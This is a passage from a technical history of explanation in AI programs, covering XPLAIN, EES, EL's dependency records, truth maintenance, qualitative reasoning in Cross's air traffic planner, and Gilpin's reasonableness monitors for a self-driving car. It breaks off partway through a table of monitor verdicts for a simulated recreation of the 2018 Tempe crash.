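The writer runs once, before any doctor uses the program. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, notes that the finished program is static. It doesn't reason about automaticity while advising on a patient, so the causal law affects the dose only through the code. One could test this influence by deleting the arrow from high calcium to automaticity and running the writer again. High calcium would no longer fit the rationale, so the new program wouldn't check for it. Deleting a step from the causal chains that Clancey wrote for MYCIN's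 rules wouldn't change MYCIN, because the rules were written before the chains.

### How XPLAIN answers "why?"

Suppose the program asks for the potassium level and the doctor types "why?". The generator finds the current step in the tree and begins its answer with the goal above that step, stating that the program is anticipating digitalis toxicity. It then fills in the blanks in the rationale to give the medical reason: low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and digitalis also increases automaticity. It uses the method to conclude that the program will reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks why the program is asking for the calcium level, the generator omits the causal steps it has just given and points out the analogy with potassium.

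Whoever writes a principle can mark some of its steps as of interest only to programmers, and every copy of the method inherits the marks. The generator now leaves these bookkeeping steps out of explanations for doctors, but can include them for someone maintaining the program.

A doctor can also ask about the principle itself. The old advisor described "check sensitivities" as six checks followed by a calculation, without saying what the six had in common. XPLAIN says that it looks for findings that cause a danger digitalis also causes, and then lists those findings. This is much more useful to a doctor wondering whether the list is complete.

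Swartout points out in the 1981 conference paper that the routines that form the sentences are not much different from the old advisor's. The explanations improved mainly because the generator had a better record to work from. But the argument relies on comparing sample explanations, and the papers report no trial in which doctors used the new ones.

Asking "why?" again moves up the tree, where the answers can become less informative. For example, one part of the program checks patients already taking digitalis for signs of poisoning, and it asks about a particular disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The answer to the first "why?" is that digitalis can cause this disturbance, which is a highly specific sign of poisoning. The answer to the second is only that assessing highly specific signs is one step in assessing toxicity. This traces the program's goals, much like the old advisor's answer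 about calcium, and gives no medical reason, because the higher-level principle has no rationale for the generator to translate.

### When a patient has two findings

The separate checks don't settle what to do for a patient with both high calcium and low potassium. A single reduction might be enough for both, or each might need its own. The writer treats this as another goal and looks for a principle that achieves it. The principle it finds runs the checks one after the other, passing the reduced dose from one to the next, but only under these conditions:

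- Neither finding causes the other. Otherwise the program would reduce the dose twice for one underlying problem.
- The effects add up, so that a patient with both findings is in more danger than a patient with one.
- Each reduction multiplies the dose by a constant. Repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose.

The writer checks the medical conditions against the causal model. The condition about multiplication restricts the code the writer may produce for the reductions. If low potassium also had a factor of 0.8, a patient with both findings would get 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. Subtracting 0.10 from 0.25 for each of three findings would give −0.05.

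### Thyroid disease and old age

The old advisor had treated myxedema and advanced age as sensitivities, alongside high calcium and low potassium. When Swartout tried to fit myxedema into the new program, it failed the condition that effects must be additive. It failed because myxedema slows the kidneys' excretion of digitalis rather than making the heart more sensitive to it, as a search of the medical literature showed. The drug then accumulates in the body. Advanced age tends to have the same effect, so both belong in the part of the program that models how quickly digitalis leaves the body.

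The distinction matters for treatment because a sensitive patient is safer with less digitalis in the body, while a patient who excretes it slowly can have the usual amount but needs smaller doses to maintain it. The old factor of 0.67 lowered the dose, so it probably adjusted treatment in the right direction, though the reasoning behind it was wrong.

This is the best evidence in Swartout's papers that stating principles can improve a program's advice as well as its explanations. Chandrasekaran and Mittal argued that a compiled table can perform just as well, which assumes that its entries are correct. Here, trying to derive an entry exposed a mistake. But this is a single episode, and a person had to look up the correct answer. Swartout also listed parts of XPLAIN that were still to be written, including a model of excretion and the routines for judging whether the treatment was working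 and adjusting the dose.

### Where the justification runs out

XPLAIN can justify reducing the dose for high calcium, but not the size of the reduction. The arrows in its causal model have no numbers, and the writer prompts the developer for any constant it needs. The old advisor used a factor of 0.75 and a threshold of 10, while XPLAIN's example uses 0.8 and 11. The causal model gives no reason to prefer either pair. It also doesn't justify the weights in the score for digitalis poisoning, which are 4 for highly specific signs, 2 for moderately specific signs and 1 for non-specific signs.

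The model also lacks evidence for its arrows, such as the claim that high calcium increases automaticity. If that claim were false, the writer would produce an unnecessary dose reduction and the generator would explain it convincingly. An automatic programmer could in principle derive everything from more basic facts, but Swartout's thesis reports that programs built this way took far too long to write anything except very simple code. XPLAIN starts from ready-made methods instead, and Swartout accepts that it can't explain everything down to basic principles.

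XPLAIN also could not explain the conditions attached to its principles, because Swartout had assumed that only programmers would be interested in them. But the 1983 paper concedes that whether the effects of two findings are additive is a medical question. XPLAIN could not have told a doctor why myxedema was no longer on the list of sensitivities.

The program also could not indicate how much its advice mattered. Its record showed where a recommendation came from, but not which parts of it a doctor could safely ignore. Suppose that at 11 p.m. it recommends giving 0.25 mg in three hours, which would mean waking the patient at 2 a.m. Digitalis stays in the body for a long time, so a few hours make little difference, and most doctors would give the dose earlier.

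Swartout also proposed keeping old versions of a program, with notes on what had changed and why. The latest Digitalis Advisor reduced the dose gradually as potassium fell, whereas earlier versions cut it by a fixed amount once potassium was below a threshold. A returning user might wonder why a patient with slightly low potassium now got a much smaller reduction. XPLAIN discarded the old version, so it could not have explained the difference. Clancey's later idea of a design rationale is similar to this proposal.

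### The cost of writing down the principles

Swartout at first planned to write the records of the program's development by hand, because building an automatic programmer just to get better explanations seemed extravagant. But if explanations are to come from an understanding of the program, somebody has to put the relevant facts and principles into a form that a computer can use. His work suggested that once this is done, having the computer write the program is not much harder. If this is right, there is no easier way to get explanations of this kind. Swartout added in the 1981 conference paper that automatic programming still had difficult problems to solve and that the conjecture "still awaits a final resolution".

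XPLAIN's program writer didn't handle several of those problems. It didn't choose between alternative ways of coding the same step, recover from dead ends or try to make the code efficient. Swartout developed it only far enough to show that the approach to explanation could work.

Swartout had two objections to working backwards from a finished program to its principles, although this would make it possible to explain programs that weren't designed to be explained. The analysis would need just as many facts and principles as XPLAIN, and a piece of code might fit more than one derivation. Clancey's experience with MYCIN's rules supports both objections.

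The reply about effort is persuasive for the programming, but most of the work was in deciding how to represent the model and the principles. Swartout says this took a major effort, while getting the automatic programmer to use them was relatively easy. The resulting program covered three sensitivities to one drug, the third being damage to the heart muscle. MYCIN covered far more medicine, and its experts could not fully explain many of their rules, so an automatic programmer would have lacked the principles it needed to derive them.

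Developers can reduce the work by writing some of the code by hand and leaving the rest to the writer. The generator can translate the handwritten code into English but can't justify it.

### Explainable Expert Systems

Neches, Swartout and Moore (1985), in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, argued that designers leave their knowledge and reasoning out of the finished system, which causes both poor explanations and difficult maintenance. Their work led to the Explainable Expert Systems (EES) framework. Swartout, Paris and Moore (1991), in *Explanations in knowledge systems*, described its main prototype, the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggests improvements to Lisp programs.

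One suggestion is to replace the command `setq` with `setf`. Both can store a value in a simple variable, but `setf` can also store one in other places, such as one part of a list. Paris's *Explainable Expert Systems*, the project's final report, shows how the framework derives this advice.

XPLAIN's writer needed a principle whose goal matched the task. The EES writer can also reformulate a task that matches nothing. It starts with "apply transformations that enhance maintainability", where a transformation is a change to the user's code, and finds no method for doing that. It then proceeds as follows:

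1. It divides the transformations into local ones, which it can judge from a single expression, and distributed ones, which involve several places in the program.
2. It replaces "enhance maintainability" with a definition from its domain model, that the new command has a more general use than the old one.
3. It lists the local transformations that meet the definition. One of them is `setq` to `setf`, and it has a method for applying that.

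The writer records each reformulation, so a definition can serve as a reason, just as a causal arrow can in XPLAIN. A user who asks why to make the change is told that it makes the program easier to maintain. If the user asks "why?" again, EES gives the definition and the difference between the two commands. MYCIN would have treated the second "why?" as a question about the next goal up. EES also stores the plan behind each explanation, which lets it infer that the user is probably asking about the last statement.

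The user can then ask what a term means, which covers some of the questions about wording that XPLAIN had not addressed. If the definition doesn't help, the user can type "Huh?" to get an example.

The justification here stops at a definition that the system's designers chose. Paris acknowledges that some programmers may not agree that `setf` makes code easier to maintain, and considers the stated reason especially important for them. That seems right for an advisory program, because users can see that the advice depends on equating "more general" with "easier to maintain" and ignore it if they disagree.

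EES made programs easier to change, because a developer could edit a fact or a principle and have the writer derive the program again instead of hunting for every affected rule. Developers still had to write the facts and principles first. Besides the Lisp adviser, the team built a prototype for diagnosing faults in computer networks, with the computer company DEC, and one for cardiologists in intensive care, with Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles. Paris describes all three as "demonstration-size" and lists no larger system from the project, so the work did not show whether building a full-scale expert system this way was practical.

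## Circuit analysis and air traffic planning: recorded reasons and qualitative physics

Most of the work on XPLAIN went into stating its medical principles. In electronics, physicists had stated the principles by the mid-nineteenth century, and a few laws cover many circuits. Under Ohm's law, the voltage across a resistor equals the current times the resistance. Under Kirchhoff's current law, the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

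EL, a program from MIT, applied these laws directly to work out a circuit's voltages and currents from the values of its components. *Heuristic Techniques in Computer Aided Circuit Analysis* (Sussman and Stallman, 1975) presented it as a new kind of circuit analysis program. Unlike MYCIN, which reasoned backwards from a goal, EL reasoned forwards, applying a law whenever it had enough facts to do so and storing the result.

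*Expert Systems Tutorial* (Stefik, 1982) illustrates this with a ladder of resistors connected to a 10-volt supply. EL labels the unknown voltage at the far end *e*. The last resistor is 5 ohms, so it carries a current of *e*/5. The same current flows through the 5-ohm resistor before it, so the voltage on the other side of that resistor is 2*e*. Working back in this way gives a supply voltage of 8*e*. EL now has two values for the same voltage, so it sets 8*e* = 10 and finds that *e* is 1.25 volts.

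### A diode and a wrong guess

A diode, which passes current in one direction only, is harder to analyse because its current depends exponentially on its voltage. Engineers often treat it as either "off", carrying no current with less than about 0.6 V across it, or "on", carrying forward current with a fixed 0.6 V across it. EL guessed a state, worked out what followed and checked the results against the guess. For a transistor, it had three states to choose from.

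Suppose a 10 V supply drives current through a 1 kΩ resistor and then a diode to ground. The program guesses that the diode is off.

| No. | Fact | Follows from | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supply is 10 V | Given | |
| 2 | The resistor is 1 kΩ | Given | |
| 3 | The diode is off | Assumption | |
| 4 | The diode current is 0 | 3 | Definition of "off" |
| 5 | The resistor current is 0 | 4 | Kirchhoff's current law |
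| 6 | The resistor voltage is 0 | 2, 5 | Ohm's law |
| 7 | The diode voltage is 10 V | 1, 6 | The two voltages add up to the supply |
| 8 | Contradiction | 3, 7 | An "off" diode has less than 0.6 V across it |

The last two columns are dependency records, which link a conclusion to the facts, assumptions and rule that produced it. *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976) describes EL, a system that attached such a record to every fact it deduced.

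To find the mistake, EL follows the records back from fact 8. It reaches facts 3 and 7, then 1 and 6, then 2 and 5, then 4, which leads to 3 again. Facts 1 and 2 describe the circuit, so EL can withdraw only the assumption in fact 3. Facts 4 to 8 then lose their support, so EL marks them "out", meaning not currently believed, but keeps them in the database. It then tries the other state.

| No. | Fact | Follows from | Rule |
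|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | The diode is on | Assumption | |
| 10 | The diode voltage is 0.6 V | 9 | Definition of "on" |
| 11 | The resistor voltage is 9.4 V | 1, 10 | The two voltages add up to the supply |
| 12 | The resistor current is 9.4 mA | 2, 11 | Ohm's law |
| 13 | The diode current is 9.4 mA, forwards | 12 | Kirchhoff's current law |

Current flows forwards through an "on" diode, so the result agrees with the guess and the analysis is finished.

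### Three uses for the same record

An engineer who asks why the current is 9.4 mA can follow the links from fact 12 to Ohm's law, the resistance and the 9.4 V, and from there to the supply and the state of the diode. EL's rules are general laws, so a record of the rules it used is most of a justification, whereas a chain of WHYs in MYCIN ended at a rule about steroids and bacteria that itself needed a reason. EL's record doesn't explain why the diode is described as having two states. Engineers chose that approximation because it makes the algebra manageable, and the record doesn't show how far a real diode departs from it.

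The same links help answer hypothetical questions. If the engineer asks what would happen with a 2 kΩ resistor, only the facts that depend on fact 2 need to be recomputed. The diode and resistor voltages stay the same, and the current becomes 4.7 mA. Stallman and Sussman also used the records to determine which facts were active under a given set of assumptions, so EL could suppose that a diode was off without mixing the consequences with those of the diode being on.

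The records also shorten the search for a consistent set of guesses. Programs had traditionally responded to a failure by changing their most recent choice. Suppose the circuit has ten more diodes on separate branches, and such a program guessed their states after guessing this one. In the worst case, it would try all 1,024 combinations of the other ten before it reconsidered the diode that caused the trouble. EL followed the links back from the contradiction and reconsidered only the guesses that had led to it, a method called dependency-directed backtracking. It also checked for contradictions first, applied the laws next, and made new guesses last, so it usually caught a bad guess early.

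EL also remembered failed combinations. If two transistors could not both be in a certain state, EL could record that pair once and rule it out for every combination of the ten diodes. *Search Algorithms for Satisfiability Problems in Combinational Switching Circuits* (Marques da Silva, 1995) later applied similar ideas to satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true.

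The diode example is easy because the contradiction depends on one guess. When a contradiction depends on several guesses, the records narrow down which ones could be wrong but don't identify the wrong one. Stefik points out that choosing among them takes knowledge of the subject, in this case of how circuits usually behave.

An engineer designing a circuit often starts with one that almost works. Sussman (1977), in *Electrical Design*, wanted a program that could find and correct the faults in its own designs. To do this, the program had to record, for every result of its analysis, exactly which assumptions that result depended on.

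### Truth maintenance

In EL's record-keeping, a new fact could support other facts but could remove one only by causing a contradiction. In *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning*, Doyle (1976) generalised the scheme so that a belief could also depend on the absence of another belief. This lets a program assume something until it finds a reason not to.

The result was the truth maintenance system, a component that stores the reasons for a program's beliefs and updates the beliefs when the reasons change. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes it as an independent module for general problem solvers, whereas EL's record-keeping was part of the language used to write the circuit rules.

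*A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) gives the usual form of a justification as two lists of statements. The justification is valid if the program believes everything on the first list and nothing on the second. The program believes a statement if at least one of its justifications is valid and the chain of support doesn't lead back to the statement itself. A statement without support is "out", which is different from being false. Both "the diode is on" and "the diode is off" can be out if the program has no reason to believe either.

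For the diode, "off" could have a justification with "on" in its second list, so that the program assumes "off" for as long as it has no reason to believe "on". Once the contradiction appears, the system proceeds as follows:

1. It traces the contradiction back to the assumption "off".
2. It stores a new statement, which Doyle calls a *nogood*, that "off" leads to a contradiction in this circuit.
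3. It uses the nogood as a justification for "on".
4. Since the program now believes "on", the justification for "off" is no longer valid, and the contradiction loses its support.

The nogood remains after the contradiction is removed, but it holds only while assuming "off" would still lead to that contradiction. If the engineer lowers the supply to 0.4 V, an "off" diode has 0.4 V across it, which is allowed. The nogood then loses its support, "on" loses its only justification, and the program returns to "off".

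With this arrangement, the program can also explain its conclusion that the diode is on, which was only an assumption in the second table. Stefik remarks that people explaining how they solved a problem tend to leave out their mistakes, which makes the route look more direct than it was, but here one mistake is part of the reason for the answer.

A dependency record still omits most of the search. Doyle's proposal defines the reasons for a fact as the facts used to derive it and excludes the order in which the program worked. The record therefore accurately shows what a conclusion depends on. If the program had made five bad guesses about unrelated diodes, however, the record for the 9.4 mA current would not include them. An engineer checking the current doesn't need to know about those guesses, but a programmer investigating why the analysis took an hour would.

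*Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) also proposed using the system to separate levels of detail, so that reasons at one level would not depend on particular results at a lower one. For example, if an engineer corrects the tank's last reading from 1.85 m to 1.86 m, the water is still "high and rising", so the reasoning based on that description does not have to change.

### Reasoning with signs

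A program can do a good deal of physics using only the sign of each quantity's change (rising, steady or falling), as in the tank's principle. To find how the sum of two quantities changes, it looks up their directions of change in a table.

| | Rising | Steady | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rising** | Rising | Rising | Unknown |
| **Steady** | Rising | Steady | Falling |
| **Falling** | Unknown | Falling | Falling |

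The table has two unknown entries because the sum of a rise and a fall depends on their sizes. A rise of 3 and a fall of 1 make a rise of 2. A rise of 1 and a fall of 3 make a fall of 2, and equal changes cancel. A program that has kept only the signs cannot distinguish these three cases.

When the signs agree, the program can reach a conclusion without knowing the exact values. If the supply voltage in the diode circuit rises while the diode is on, the diode voltage stays steady, so the resistor voltage and the current both rise, whatever the resistance. But if the resistance also increases, the signs don't determine whether the current rises or falls.

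Signs also don't distinguish causes from effects. Coiera (1992) observes in *The qualitative representation of physical systems* that one can read *V* = *IR* as a rise in voltage causing a rise in current, but the equation doesn't contain this direction. Somebody has to add it from an understanding of the circuit.

Kenneth Forbus ran into this problem in 1980 while working on STEAMER, a training system for operators of steam propulsion plants. In *Qualitative process theory*, Forbus (1993) recalls spending two weeks using signs to build a very successful demonstration that explained how a pressure-reducing valve worked. He then spent two months trying to model other parts of the plant the same way and mostly failed, partly because the program often needed to compare a quantity with several others, or to know which of two was changing faster.

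Some of the explanations also got causes wrong. From an equation relating heat, temperature and mass, a program can conclude that more heat raises the temperature, which is a plausible account of what happens in a boiler. The same equation equally allows it to conclude that more heat reduces the amount of material, which is not plausible.

Forbus's qualitative process theory avoids the second conclusion by tracing every change to a physical process, such as a flow of heat or liquid, unless a person makes the change, for example by opening a valve. A process runs only under certain conditions; for example, heat flows only between things at different temperatures. The process changes some quantities directly, and others change as a result. A flow of heat changes the heat in the boiler and a flow of water changes the mass, while the temperature depends on both. Adding heat therefore raises the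 temperature, but it can't make the mass fall unless some process removes material.

In the tank, the process is the flow of water through the inlet. A system can justify closing the valve by citing that process, which is more informative than citing an equation that happens to contain both inflow and level.

### An air traffic planner

Cross's *Qualitative Reasoning in an Expert System Framework* (1983) used signs to justify decisions that a program had made by other means. The program planned high-altitude air traffic in a simulation of eight sectors around Chicago. Cross took the program's methods from interviews with controllers and from their training material.

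The planner looked for pairs of aircraft that would come too close to each other and grouped related conflicts. For each group, it chose an aircraft to move and tried a list of commands in order of preference. It rejected any command that the aircraft couldn't carry out or that would cause a new conflict. One training problem contained nine conflicts. A novice would have treated them as nine problems, the planner reduced them to five, and the experienced controllers Cross interviewed saw three.

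In the printed solution for one of those five problems, the planner considers a turn, then a climb, then a descent. The first two fail its checks, so it orders a descent to 37,000 feet. Cross adds that the program had no procedure for turns yet when it worked on this problem. A reader would naturally assume that a turn had been unsafe, so even a record of steps can mislead when it doesn't distinguish a command that failed from one that was unavailable.

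Controllers try to save fuel as well as keep aircraft apart. They know that jets usually burn less fuel at higher altitudes, and the planner's order of preference reflects this. The reason comes from equations for lift, drag and thrust, which are too complicated to work through while directing traffic. Cross gave the program those equations so that it could show afterwards that a plan was reasonable.

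The program first turned the equations into a network of positive and negative links. For each variable in an equation, it worked out whether a small increase would raise or lower the result. For example, one part of an aircraft's drag is proportional to the square of its speed, so the program drew a positive link from speed to drag. It also kept the size of the effect in case it needed a number later.

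The program then connected this network to a simpler one that Cross had written by hand. The simpler network contained general ideas from Newton's laws, such as velocity, propulsive force (thrust, for an aircraft) and resistive force (drag). The program could therefore give an explanation in terms of aircraft or in terms of forces, depending on how much aeronautics the controller knew. To have the program reason about a car climbing a hill, Cross replaced the aircraft equations and kept the network of general ideas. The program concluded that the driver could maintain speed by opening the throttle or changing to a lower gear.

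The method works well for a command to fly faster at the same altitude:

1. To gain speed, the aircraft needs more thrust or less drag.
2. Drag can't fall, because the speed is going up and the air density is constant at a fixed altitude. The pilot must therefore open the throttle. If it is already fully open, the aircraft can't obey the command.
3. More speed also increases lift, which would make the aircraft climb. Something has to reduce the lift again.
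4. The possibilities are the wing area, the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the amount of extra lift the wing gains as that angle increases. In high-altitude flight, only the angle of attack can change, so the pilot lowers it.

No step adds an increase to a decrease unless other information determines the result, so the only number the program needs is the throttle setting.

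Cross was cautious about calling this understanding. The network of general ideas alone "only provides the illusion of automated understanding", because a person wrote it. Cross attributed understanding instead to the program's ability to translate between those ideas and the equations. This ability improves on storing an explanation beside each rule because it also works for equations added later.

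### Showing that a plan is sound and reporting where it came from

Suppose the planning program orders a climb and a controller asks why. The program can reply that the air is thinner higher up, so the aircraft will have less drag, need less thrust and use less fuel. This is a good reason to climb if the physics is right for that aircraft.

The reply is unfaithful as a report of how the planner chose the climb. The planner chose it because climbs come before descents in a table of preferences, and because the command passed its checks. Those checks covered safety and what the aircraft could do, but not whether the climb would save fuel.

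One of Cross's examples, a heavy Boeing 747 already above its most economical altitude, shows the difference. The preferences depend on the type of conflict and on whether the aircraft is climbing, descending or level. They don't depend on its weight, so for this 747 in level flight the planner would still try a climb before a descent. Anyone who took the fuel explanation to be the planner's actual reason would expect it to try the descent first.

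Physics may still have influenced the rule indirectly. Controllers may have learned to prefer climbs partly because jets save fuel at high altitudes, and Cross copied their preferences. This would resemble the tank example, in which an engineer derived a rule from a law, except that nobody recorded a derivation here. Cross also acknowledges that a controller may not be able to prove the heuristic. Coiera cites a report that experts readily give different causal explanations for similar events, depending on the context, so it is risky to assume that a controller's explanation is the one that originally led to the rule.

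Cross used the same procedure to justify other people's plans. One proposed method had aircraft begin their descent about 40 miles earlier than usual, with the engines idling. The program could work out from the equations how the pilot would control the speed, although it had no information about how the inventors had arrived at the method. It could justify a plan chosen at random equally well.

This independence also makes the justification useful. A calculation from the drag equations can show that a preference is wrong, as it does for the heavy 747, while an explanation that only repeats the preference can't. Swartout found the mistake about thyroid disease similarly. A supervisor deciding whether to approve a climb needs to know whether the plan is sound. Someone investigating why the planner keeps sending heavy aircraft too high needs to see the table of preferences, and a persuasive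 account of air density would mislead them.

Changing a principle can show whether it produces a system's decisions or only justifies them. If a programmer altered Ohm's law in EL, the currents it calculates would change. Removing one of XPLAIN's causal links would likewise change its checks. But if a programmer rewrote the drag equation in Cross's planner, the planner would order the same climbs and either justify them differently or fail to justify them.

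### What ambiguity costs

The claim that thinner air reduces drag is also less certain than it sounds. Drag has two parts. Parasitic drag comes from pushing the aircraft through the air, and induced drag is a by-product of lift. In simplified form,

*D* = *aρV*² + *bW*²/(*ρV*²),

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *V* is the speed, *W* is the weight, and *a* and *b* depend on the shape of the aircraft. When the aircraft climbs at a constant speed, *ρ* falls. The first term falls with it, but the second rises. The program has to add a fall to a rise, and the table of signs gives no answer.

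So the signs alone give no reason for or against the climb. A program could explore every possibility, but each unknown sum has three outcomes, so three in succession give up to 27 cases. Most of these would describe things the actual aircraft will never do.

The amounts of parasitic and induced drag are enough to determine whether a climb reduces total drag. Suppose parasitic drag is 60 units and induced drag is 40, and the aircraft climbs until the air is 10% thinner. Parasitic drag falls to 54 and induced drag rises to 44.4, so the total drops from 100 to 98.4. If parasitic drag starts at 40 and induced drag at 60, they become 36 and 66.7, and the total rises to 102.7.

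Whether a small climb saves fuel depends on which part of the drag is larger. Drag is lowest at the speed where the two parts are equal. Jets normally cruise faster than that, so parasitic drag is usually larger and the controllers' heuristic usually works. The program compares the two parts numerically to determine which explanation is true. It can then give the controller a qualitative explanation without the numbers: most of the drag is parasitic, and thinner air reduces parasitic drag, so the climb saves fuel.

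Cross's program resolved such cases by calculating both kinds of drag from the exact equations. It also had to account for time, because an aircraft climbs at full throttle and so burns extra fuel. If the climb uses an extra 300 kg and the new altitude saves 10 kg a minute, the aircraft must stay there for more than half an hour to save fuel overall. The direction of each change is clear, but whether to climb still depends on how large the changes are and how long they last.

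Feedback raises a similar problem. More thrust increases the speed, which increases the drag, which opposes the thrust. The program could recognise this kind of loop by counting the links that reverse the direction of a change: an odd number means that the loop resists the original change. That shows that the speed will tend to settle, but not how soon. For an estimate, Cross treated the force as changing in a straight line near the current speed. If the drag is *KV*², the time the aircraft takes to adjust is roughly

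*M*/(2*KV*₀),

where *M* is its mass and *V*₀ is its starting speed. An aircraft with twice the mass takes twice as long. Cross puts the typical figure at about ten seconds, which is short enough to ignore when planning a long flight.

The calculations need data that the signs did not, including the aircraft's weight, and their results hold only while those data stay the same. Cross mentions military aircraft that take on several hundred thousand pounds of fuel in flight. Induced drag depends on the square of the weight, so if such an aircraft became 30% heavier, the 40 units of induced drag in the first example would grow to about 68 at the same speed and altitude. Parasitic drag would still be 60, so a small climb would now waste fuel. If the program had stored a dependency record linking its conclusion to the weight, as EL linked a current to a resistance, it could withdraw the justification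 as soon as refueling began.

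## A self-driving car whose parts must explain themselves to one another

Cross's planner received the height and speed of every aircraft as numbers, but a self-driving car has to work out what is around it from camera images and laser reflections. Engineers usually give that job to neural networks, which output labels such as "bicycle" without reasons. Gilpin's MIT doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), treats the networks as black boxes and puts symbolic layers on top of them. These layers turn the output of each part of the car into short qualitative statements, check them against common sense, and use goals such as passenger safety to settle conflicts between them. Sussman, one of the creators of EL, supervised the thesis with Lalana Kagal, and the first system in the thesis applies methods similar to EL's to a car.

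### Explaining a skid from the log

The brakes, wheel sensors and other components of a modern car exchange short messages over an internal network. Gilpin wanted a program that could read a log of these messages after an accident and explain what had happened. The logs came from a simulated car, which Gilpin drove round a model of a motorway exit until it skidded, with only the rear wheels losing their grip.

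The simulator recorded a snapshot every 0.005 seconds. The program picked out the periods when the car was braking, turning or accelerating, described the changes in each as rising, falling or steady, and passed these descriptions to a propagator network. The network has cells, which each hold the program's information about one quantity, and propagators, small programs that each enforce one relation between cells. When a cell changes, its propagators compute the consequences and add them to the neighbouring cells. For example, a soft tyre has a smaller radius and must turn faster to cover the same distance, so one propagator links falling pressure to rising rotation. Each cell also records what its value depends on, so a user can ask for the reasons behind it.

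For the skid, the program gave roughly this explanation:

1. The force on the rear wheels went beyond the limit of their grip.
2. The friction under the rear tyres must therefore have fallen.
3. The force pressing those tyres onto the road must therefore have fallen.
4. The accelerometer readings are consistent with this.

It added that the pressing force had risen at the right front wheel and fallen at the other three. In an ordinary left turn, it had risen at both right wheels and fallen at both left ones. The difference makes sense because turning left shifts a car's weight to the right and braking shifts it forwards. These effects oppose each other at the right rear wheel, so their signs alone don't determine whether the force there rises or falls. Gilpin's physics model calculates the forces and then describes them in words, much as Cross's program did with drag.

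The word "must" overstates the certainty of the third step, because the inference is safe only if the road surface stays the same. The greatest friction a tyre can provide is *μN*, where *N* is the force pressing it onto the road and *μ* depends on the tyre and road surfaces. On a patch of ice, *μ* falls and the car can skid with no change in *N*.

### Checking a label against common sense

Gilpin could build this model because engineers know how brakes and tyres work. Nobody has a comparable model of a network that labels images, so Gilpin designed the reasonableness monitor for such parts. It checks a system's output without looking inside the system.

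Suppose a vision system produces the description "a mailbox crossing the street". The monitor proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the description into an actor (the mailbox), an action (crossing) and an object (the street).
2. It searches ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, for a link between "cross" and one of a few basic physical actions. It finds "move".
3. It searches for "mailbox" in the same way and finds that a mailbox is an object.
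4. It applies a rule that only people, animals and vehicles can move by themselves, and concludes that the description is unreasonable.

If the description ends with "in a hurricane", the monitor changes the action from "move" to "propel". Weather can propel objects, so the description becomes reasonable.

Gilpin tested the monitor on 100 invented descriptions, half of them reasonable, and it misjudged 18. Faulty or missing links in ConceptNet caused 14 of these errors, and the sentence parser caused the other four. The monitor once judged it reasonable for a hamburger to cross the street, explaining that "a hamburger is an animal that can move on its own", because ConceptNet classed hamburgers as food and food as an animal. This explanation is faithful, since those links did produce the verdict, but it is false because food is not an animal. A false causal link in XPLAIN would likewise produce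 a false justification.

A later version of the monitor also checked driving plans against rules from the Massachusetts driver's handbook. It was right on all 24 test cases, which covered every combination of four traffic-light states and three manoeuvres, with and without a pedestrian.

Gilpin then asked 100 people, recruited online, to rate 40 of the monitors' explanations from 1 (not convincing) to 5 (very convincing). Half of the explanations concerned driving plans and half scene descriptions. The average rating was 3.94. People gave slightly higher ratings to explanations of why something was reasonable than to explanations of why it was not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

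This study measured whether the explanations were plausible, not whether they were faithful, and it didn't test whether they helped anyone catch a mistake. A more informative study would have included explanations like the one about the hamburger, but in less obvious cases, and counted how often people accepted them.

### Passenger safety as a goal tree

The full architecture has a monitor for each of three parts of the car. *Vision* supplies labels. *Lidar*, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, supplies the sizes, positions and movements of objects. *Tactics* covers braking, steering and power.

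Turning lidar readings into words takes some geometry. If the pulses that hit the two edges of an object travel distances *d*₁ and *d*₂, and the angle between them is *θ*, the object's width *x* is given by

*x*² = *d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2*d*₁*d*₂ cos *θ*.

A car 2 m wide whose edges are both 4 m away fills about 29 degrees of the view. Gilpin's simulated lidar sent a pulse every 2 degrees, so 14 or 15 neighbouring hits at that distance suggest a car. A pedestrian would produce far fewer, so the number of hits is a reason for the label "car" that a person can check.

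A component called the synthesizer receives the monitors' verdicts and reasons. When they conflict, it tests them against a list of goals in order of importance: passenger safety, the passenger's feeling of safety, comfort, and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only passenger safety. For two successive moments *s* and *t*, its goal tree is:

- The passenger is safe if **both** of these hold:
  - **Safe transition:** the car has the same velocity at *s* and at *t*.
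  - **No threatening objects:** at *s* and again at *t*, every object meets **at least one** of these conditions:
    - it is not moving;
    - it is not near the car;
    - it is not large.

A threat is therefore an object that fails all three conditions at once. In logical notation, for an object *x* at a moment *s*,

threat(*x*, *s*) ⇔ moving(*x*, *s*) ∧ near(*x*, *s*) ∧ large(*x*, *s*).

"Velocity" here is a qualitative description, so small changes of speed don't matter.

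The tree is easy to read and therefore easy to criticise. It doesn't count a lorry standing across the lane as a threat, because the lorry isn't moving, and it may miss a small child running into the road, who might not count as large. Gilpin's formula also makes these conditions only sufficient for safety, not necessary. A driver who slows down for a cyclist breaks the velocity condition and is probably safer for it, so the synthesizer can't treat every failure of the tree as a danger.

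### The simulated crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Gilpin used the investigators' preliminary report to recreate the crash in CARLA, a driving simulator. According to the report, the software had classified the woman as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle.

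The recreation needed some help. CARLA couldn't simulate a person walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin adjusted the lidar data to reflect the bicycle's length. Gilpin also entered the changing vision labels by hand instead of running a network on the images. The monitors then gave these verdicts:

| Part | Description | Verdict | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | A vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in the same place | Unreasonable: the labels have nothing in common except a possible location | Discount |
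| Lidar | A large moving object | Reasonable | Avoid it |
| Tactics | Fast and straight for the last 10 seconds | Reasonable | Proceed |

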